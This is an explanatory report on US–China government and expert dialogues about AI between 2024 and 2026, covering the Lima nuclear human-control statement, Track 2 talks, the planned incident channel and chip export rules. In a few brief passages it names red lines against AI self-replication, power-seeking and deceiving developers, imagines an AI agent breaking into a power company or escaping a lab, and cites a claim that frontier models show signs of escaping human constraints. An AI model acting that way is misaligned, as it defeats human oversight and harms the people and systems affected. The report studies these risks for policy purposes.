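American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks about AI. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had been discussing military AI in unofficial meetings since 2019, and some of them believe they helped bring about the agreement.

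### What the two sides wanted from Geneva

On 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks but didn't settle what they were for. The White House said the purpose was to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety. The Chinese statement was vaguer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted. A few days before the summit, the South China Morning Post had reported that the presidents would pledge to ban AI from drones and from the control of nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense, but they made no such pledge.

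The table compares the two delegations and what they raised in Geneva. The American column comes from the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese column from Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, which translates the foreign ministry's summary.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
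| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | Department of Commerce | Science and industry ministries, economic planning agency, internet regulator, Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with open lines of communication about its risks | Global rules on AI, with the United Nations in the leading role |
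| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Watson gave no examples of Chinese misuse. The Chinese delegation complained mainly about chips, although American officials had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls.

Several American specialists blame the poor result on a mismatch between the delegations. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The official delegate lists only partly support this. China also sent people from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and the two Americans in charge were policy officials. But a diplomat responsible for relations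 with the United States led the Chinese side, and he naturally treated AI as one part of that relationship.

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, puts more of the blame on poor preparation. In *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. The governments had spent months preparing, according to China-US Focus (2024), but that evidently didn't produce a shared agenda.

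American officials had set a modest goal. Before the meeting, one told reporters that "communication on critical AI risks can make the world safer", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. A single day of talks could achieve that only if more followed.

### Why there was no second round

In August 2024, ten weeks before the American election, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese summary in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*.

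Neither government has publicly explained why the second round never took place. Beijing had little reason to start a long technical discussion with an administration that might be gone in January. Donald Trump then won the election, and his administration did not resume the talks. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) also dates the break to his return. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two leaders didn't discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to CNAS (2026).

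The change of president can't fully explain the lack of a second round of talks, because Beijing reached an agreement with the outgoing Biden administration that autumn. The agreement was one sentence long and did not cover chips, which probably made it easier to complete than a second round.

### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024, in Lima. The table compares the White House's account, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), with the Chinese foreign ministry's English text, which appears in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*.

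| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over it | The presidents "stressed the need to maintain human control" over it |
| AI risks and safety | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks and improve safety | No mention |
| Military AI | The leaders stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention |
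| International cooperation on AI | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it | The presidents affirmed the need to enhance it |

The two governments agree almost word for word on human control of nuclear weapons. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, makes the meaning plainer by adding that humans should have control "instead of AI".

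The missing line on military AI is odd, because China had called for a "prudent and responsible" attitude to it in its Global AI Governance Initiative a year earlier. Beijing probably didn't object to the words, but it may not have wanted to present them as an agreement with Washington.

The promise about nuclear weapons is narrow. It is a statement of principle in two separate summaries, with no treaty behind it, and neither government defined "human control". It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind that decision. Suppose an early-warning system that uses AI reports 200 incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If he orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but he has relied on a report he had no time to check. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) discusses more broadly how governments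 could manage the risks of AI in nuclear command.

American policy already went further. The Biden administration had promised since 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed similar wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul, but China didn't. Two months later, China accepted the shorter version. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked what had changed in Beijing, and Sullivan said he couldn't speak for the Chinese.

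### Could anyone check it?

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the Lima promise. Each can count the other's missile silos from satellite images, but the images can't show what software a command post runs, and both countries guard their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else. Even an inspector inside a command post would struggle to tell whether an officer weighs a machine's advice or always accepts it.

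Verification matters less for a promise that neither side gains by breaking, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of either country giving AI control of its nuclear weapons. The Washington–Moscow hotline likewise gave neither side a reason to cheat.

The one real reason a government may be tempted to automate nuclear launches is fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make sure it could still retaliate. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more reason to worry about a first strike. Its promise could therefore be more informative than the American one, but a government that had secretly built such a system would probably make the same promise.

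Sullivan defends the statement on the grounds that governments have to start somewhere. He told reporters in Lima that there was a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He later told PBS that the sentence took nearly a year to negotiate. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and that the negotiators settled only the timing and context of the announcement.

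Both accounts can be true. If China already followed the policy, the Lima statement didn't change how it handled its weapons. But Beijing had long avoided discussing its nuclear forces with Washington, so a joint statement about them was a change in its diplomacy. Nothing obliged the next American president to uphold the agreement. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had assurances that Trump would carry it out.

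### The unofficial dialogues

Former officials, scholars and scientists had been holding unofficial talks long before the governments met in Geneva. Diplomats call such talks "Track 2", to distinguish them from "Track 1" talks between governments.

The longest-running exchange on military AI is between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). At a public event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants said they published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak freely. Each team also wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail, which Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considers some of its most useful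 work. He argued that if each country believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners and rush.

The teams also played through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, never said which country had caused the accident, so neither team had to defend its own side. In August 2024 the teams published a glossary. Where the two governments defined a term such as "autonomous weapons system" differently, the teams compared the definitions instead of inventing a compromise.

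Another group, which worked on accidents, met in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In one exercise, a faulty algorithm makes a weapon kill a pilot from the other country. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the two militaries had already done a lot of work on safety standards, so the group began drafting guidelines for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

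These dialogues are supposed to influence governments through experts who have contacts in them. The experts look for wording that both sides can accept and describe it to officials at home, whose governments can then adopt the idea or deny any connection with it. A former American official told DefenseScoop that he and his colleagues could "basically debrief over a beer" with people they used to work with. His group also met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards.

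The International Dialogues on AI Safety rely more on scientific reputation. They bring together leading researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. At their first meeting, in England in October 2023, they called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines for AI systems:

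- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- unduly increasing their own power
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own
- deceiving their developers or regulators about their ability to do any of these things

In Venice that September, they proposed that each country create an AI safety authority and that an international body coordinate these authorities. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, and governments would prepare together for AI emergencies.

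### Did the experts shape the Lima statement?

The best evidence that unofficial dialogue influenced the two governments comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in the spring of 2024, reported that both teams agreed that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden and Xi adopted nearly the same principle about seven months later. Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not claim that the dialogue had caused the agreement.

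American officials didn't need the experts to give them the idea, which had been US policy since 2022. In a June 2023 speech, Sullivan proposed that nuclear powers adopt it together, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024, just before Geneva, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise made by the United States, Britain and France. The idea is also simple enough for two groups to arrive at it separately.

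So any influence the experts had was probably greater in Beijing. Chinese experts had examined the principle with Americans for years and could tell their government that it was not a trap. This is plausible, but no Chinese official has confirmed it, and China still declined to endorse the Seoul document in September, months after its experts had agreed on the principle. The experts most likely made agreement somewhat easier, but officials could probably have agreed on the same sentence without them.

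One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been on the agenda at Woodside without unofficial dialogues. This broader claim is less convincing, because the presidents already had plenty of reasons to discuss AI. By November 2023 ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year, and two weeks before the summit both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.

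The scientists' dialogues probably contributed little to the Lima agreement, since none of their five red lines concerns control of nuclear weapons. But they may have influenced Chinese policy. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Yao and his colleagues are prominent enough for Chinese leaders to have heard their views, but the Party also had its own reasons to want control over a powerful technology.

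### An empty exchange or useful groundwork

Critics of the 2024 talks can point out that they did nothing to slow the conflict over technology. Within three weeks of the Lima meeting, both governments had imposed new export restrictions. The AI talks also did not continue under the next American president. According to Fudan University, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, sees US–China technology dialogues as mostly process with little substance, which is a fair description of the Geneva talks.

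Defenders reply that first meetings rarely produce much and that the Lima statement gave later negotiators a starting point. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. CNAS wanted Trump to reaffirm it and have experts discuss AI in nuclear operations in more detail. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS.

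The 2024 talks don't seem to have caused the new dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander date the push for it to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses. Singer adds that Chinese researchers had by then begun testing models for extreme risks, so Americans were no longer alone in the worries they had in 2024.

The failure in Geneva was useful mainly as a warning. Hass wants the governments to agree on an agenda before they meet. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks and want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts. In July 2026 they feared that the delegations could be mismatched again, because Beijing was rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, as its representative.

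## The 2026 talks: Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they discussed AI each time. In September they agreed to hold an official dialogue and to set up an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. The United States announced its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the presidents still met. Very little is public about how the dialogue or the channel will work.

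### An understanding in Beijing

Trump's visit to China in May was the first by an American president since 2017. Afterwards the White House said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Chinese officials used nearly the same phrase after both later meetings. The most concrete result was a Board of Trade, a joint body that picks goods for lower tariffs.

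The presidents also discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Tsinghua University's security centre, which runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, dates the decision to start new official talks to this summit. Both accounts can be right if the presidents agreed to talk and left the terms for later. Stan also reports that in mid-September the chips Washington had licensed for China still weren't shipping.

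### The trade negotiators take over

In Geneva in 2024, American security officials met a Chinese diplomat responsible for relations with the United States. In 2026 the two governments gave the preparations to their lead trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two men met in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's arrival, and their teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent focused on creating that channel.

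This solved one of the problems in Geneva, because the two leading officials now had similar jobs and knew each other well. They could also reach their presidents quickly. But AI safety became one more item for men whose main business is tariffs, which makes it easier to trade one for the other. Neither is an AI specialist. Specialists were meeting elsewhere, in what *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described as an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities.

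Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump announced that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But at the White House that day, Xi publicly called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump may have meant only that neither government wanted the other to limit its developers, which is probably true.

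### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. The table compares the parts on AI. The American wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the White House fact sheet, and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

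| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
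| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments clearly worked from a common draft. This is a real improvement on the separate complaints that came out of Geneva.

The small difference over the date could have mattered, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both presidents already planned to be in Shenzhen on 19 November, however, so they probably had the same occasion in mind. The phrase "next exchange" implies that one had already taken place. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Since the Geneva talks came earlier, this must mean the first dialogue of the new series, most likely the talks in New York.

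The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference between the terms is mostly branding. But most specialists use it for a system far more capable than any human, and an official who took "SI incident" in that sense might not report an ordinary hacking agent. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government, however, used "AI" throughout its September text and again in November. Either Beijing agreed and then ignored the agreement in its English texts, or the White House overstated the agreement.

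Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the purpose more broadly than either text. He said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Beijing listed the AI dialogue seventh among eight results.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which may matter as much for safety. If an autonomous drone hits a ship in the South China Sea, military officers will have to respond before Treasury officials hear about it.

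### How an incident channel could work

Neither September text specifies who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what a government must do after an alert. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what kinds of notification each side would give. The following is therefore a sketch of how the channel could work, not a description of the actual arrangement.

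In the earlier example, an AI agent breaks into an American power company from servers in China. The company notices at two in the morning and tells the American government, whose analysts trace the agent to a Chinese data centre. A duty officer in Washington sends a written message with the time, the internet addresses, a short description of the agent's activity and a request to isolate the servers. A duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt within minutes and calls someone who can give orders to the data centre. Its engineers disconnect the servers and save their records. A few hours later Beijing sends what it has learned, even if that is only that the data centre's customer used a false name. Specialists from both sides compare their findings the following week, after the emergency is over.

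Companies hold most of the facts about an AI incident. A government tracks its own missiles, but it may learn that a model has behaved dangerously only when the developer reports it. If the developer reports late, any warning the government sends through a channel between Beijing and Washington will also be late. Each government would need its developers and cloud providers to report serious incidents within hours, and would need a contact at each company who can be reached at any time.

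Treasury officials negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry isn't the obvious agency to staff a desk that traces intrusions at night. The US State Department has a round-the-clock centre for nuclear notifications, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send cyber warnings through their nuclear centres too. China could use its foreign ministry, its internet regulator or its police. The police could probably shut down a server fastest, but offices with hacking expertise tend to work closely with their government's own hackers. American officials may hesitate to tell such an office exactly which weakness an agent has found in the power grid. They would find a diplomatic desk easier to trust, though it would act more slowly.

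**Incidents.** The hard cases are those in which a government would want to receive a warning but not to send one.

| Incident | Why the other side would want to know | Why a government might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks foreign networks without anyone's instruction | It could mistake the attack for a deliberate one | Embarrassment, and claims for damages |
| Thieves copy a dangerous unreleased model | The thieves may use it anywhere | The warning reveals that the model exists |
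| A published open-weight model turns out to help make a pathogen | Nobody can recall the copies, but hospitals and laboratories can prepare | The developer may be a national champion |
| A government's own hackers lose control of an AI tool | The tool may spread beyond its target | The government would have to admit the operation |

The last case may be the most dangerous and is the least likely to prompt a call. Criminals' use of AI belongs on the list only when the harm is great, such as when lives are in danger, an essential service is lost, or an operator can't stop a system. If each government reported every AI-assisted break-in, and there were a thousand a year, the duty desk would receive about three alerts a day and might treat a real emergency as routine.

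**After the alert.** The lightest duty for a government that receives an alert would be to confirm receipt. Heavier ones would be to share basic facts, to act against the source, and to let the other side see the evidence. Even the lighter duties require a rule about how the receiving government may use what it learns. If Beijing reported that an agent had escaped from an Alibaba laboratory, and the Commerce Department used the report to put Alibaba on its trade blacklist, Beijing wouldn't send a second report. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in aviation by giving pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own honest mistakes. A president could promise that his officials wouldn't use an alert in a trade case, but he couldn't make that promise for Congress.

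All this would take a lot of work, and the two presidents announced the channel in only one sentence. But none of it requires either country to slow its AI development, and two competent teams could settle most of it in a few months.

### Bessent's speech

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct line to handle serious incidents.

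The September texts had provided only for an exchange of views, so testing gave the dialogue a concrete subject. Testing is a sensible choice because a laboratory can explain how it looks for a dangerous ability without explaining how it built the model. But the tests themselves can reveal sensitive information. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains detailed questions about pathogens, and a test of hacking skill shows which kinds of weakness the testers know about. The officials will have to decide which tests to describe only in outline.

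Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he described the American aim in trade as "to de-risk, not to decouple", meaning to reduce dangerous dependence without ending most business. He took particular pride in how often the presidents met. With a fourth meeting planned for Miami in December, the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year.

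### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November during APEC, the yearly summit of Pacific economies. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The plan could include AI, though Xinhua didn't report that it would.

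Trump objected to international rules, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Yet Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good to have, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In September he had expected no moves toward guardrails.

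His statements are compatible if by "regulation" he means laws that bind American companies and by "guardrails" he means understandings between governments, such as a promise to report accidents. A dialogue could produce such guardrails without limiting what any company builds, but that dialogue would be little help to anyone hoping the two governments will agree to hold back dangerous models.

The AI exchange promised for November was probably just the presidents' conversation at the Shenzhen summit and whatever their advisers said around it. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of it nor his remarks afterwards mention a separate session of AI officials or experts. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced the date of the Board of Trade's first meeting, held by video on 13 November, and a plan for a farm-trade group to meet soon,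 Ng reported. AI experts may have met quietly, and if they did, the dialogue is going better than it appears.

### Humans in military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither president had emphasised this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent described it as covering "major military actions", and then as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

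These versions would allow very different things. Suppose a commander sends 500 drones to search a strait for enemy ships and lets each one pick its own target if it loses radio contact. The commander has kept a promise about starting major operations, because a human started this one, but has broken a promise about "any military decisions", because no human decides on any of the attacks. The second promise would change how both armed forces plan to fight. The first would require almost no change, and the Pentagon's policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

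Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't confirm the agreement. Xi's sentence about human control would logically cover weapons, but Xinhua reported it only as something he called for and didn't mention the military. The Chinese text from Lima also left out military AI, but there the two governments had at least agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, is therefore much broader than the Lima statement but much less certain.

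Bessent had no obvious reason to invent his account, and the simplest explanation is that the presidents discussed the subject and found nothing to argue over. But officers still have no rule to follow. The evidence would be stronger if the two defence ministries defined a major operation in writing, perhaps in the crisis memorandum they are negotiating.

Later the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin of Russia, and the three leaders issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The declaration was an opportunity to put something about AI and nuclear weapons in writing, but the other points Reuters reported from it concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, and none of them extends the Lima principle to Russia.

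### What the chip rule tested

The US rule on remote access was a strong test of whether the two governments would keep talking during a dispute. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, also heads the Treasury, which helped write the rule. Beijing warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release. Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug and the national anthems, and the two presidents met on the 19th as planned.

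In 2022 China cancelled several kinds of military talks in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so its restraint this time deserves some credit. But both presidents had strong reasons to meet that had nothing to do with AI. Xi was hosting a large summit and would have spoiled it by sending his most important guest away. Trump's party had just lost Congress, and analysts told Reuters that he had come to improve his standing.

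The presidents' meeting is weak evidence that the AI dialogue was robust enough to survive a serious quarrel. In a rough calculation, an observer starts with a 50% estimate that it was. If the presidents would have met 95% of the time with a robust dialogue and 85% of the time with a fragile one, their meeting should raise that estimate only to about 53%. A working meeting of AI officials in the same week would have been stronger evidence. If it would go ahead 80% of the time with a robust dialogue and 30% with a fragile one, it would raise the estimate from 50% to about 73%.

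The chip rule also shows that Washington doesn't treat the talks as a reason to hold back new restrictions. This is encouraging for the incident channel, which would rarely work if it depended on the two governments not restricting each other. But it weakens the case for expecting dialogue to slow the restrictions.

The talks show few of the other signs of a successful dialogue. The incident channel has been announced, but no contacts have been named and no tests reported. The two governments' accounts matched well in September but badly in November, when only the American side described an agreement on military decisions. Neither side has publicly given up anything useful for the sake of the dialogue. If Washington gave private notice of the chip rule, that was a modest change in behaviour, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

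### Supporters and sceptics in the United States

The dialogue can be useful without a breakthrough. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced none, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. On this view, the groups matter mainly because their members know each other and have a procedure to follow. Maintaining these contacts takes little effort, and they become more valuable as AI agents do more on their own.

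Supporters can also point to the chip rule, which tightened Washington's controls in November even though sceptics often fear that it will soften them to keep the talks friendly. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, and that this competition wouldn't affect the agreement on military decisions.

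Sceptics also have considerable evidence. More than six months after Beijing, the AI talks have publicly produced only a few sentences, one of which China has not confirmed. In the sceptics' view, Beijing gets the prestige of managing the world's most important technology as Washington's equal and gives up nothing in return. They also argue that if Beijing is worried about AI incidents, it could start by acting against hackers in China who use AI, which it can do without a channel. A channel might even help a guilty government by giving it somewhere to deny responsibility politely while an attack continues. This objection is the strongest, and it is a reason to agree on deadlines for answers, so that silence or delay counts as evidence.

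Domestic politics are also difficult. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the three-way summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing to adversaries for a photograph. Schumer was not talking about AI, but an AI agreement that rests on Trump's friendship with Xi will attract some of the same criticism, and a later president may reject it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which hints at this risk.

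Outside governments also had reason to be uneasy. After the three-way declaration, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, told Reuters that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

### What Beijing wants

Xi has been more consistent than Trump. In September and again in November, he asked for cooperation on safety and for human control of AI. These positions also suit China's interests. China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it gains if the United States accepts common rules. Supporting such rules also makes China look responsible to the developing countries it is courting with open-weight models.

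However, Chinese worry about AI seems to be more than a diplomatic position. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

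The *Qiushi* essay is not action, but it probably wasn't written to impress Americans, since the journal is mainly for Party officials and Beijing has easier ways to do that. Officials who read in it that AI could escape control have a reason to take an alert seriously. They also have a reason to tighten the Party's control over Chinese developers, which may be the essay's more immediate purpose.

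A Chinese sceptic of the dialogue could base almost the whole case against it on Bessent's interview of 20 November. Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said that American laboratories must stay ahead, that Chinese chips were probably "many years behind", and that Chinese access to rented American chips "has been curtailed". Someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States wants China to be careful and slow without being careful or slow itself. The best reply is that the incident channel does not require anyone to slow down. That reply is weaker for the exchange on testing, because a Chinese developer that delays a model to test it loses time in a race that Washington openly intends to win.

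### Miami in mid-December

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. As early as July, the Trump administration was treating the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). Trade will be the most urgent business, because the two governments haven't completed the planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side and their truce expires on 10 January 2027.

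That deadline is a risk for the AI dialogue because Bessent and He also lead the trade talks, and the dialogue has no published date of its own after November. If the truce negotiations go badly, they will have little time to work on duty officers and definitions. They could reduce the risk by handing the incident channel to a technical team before the presidents arrive and setting a date for the first test message.
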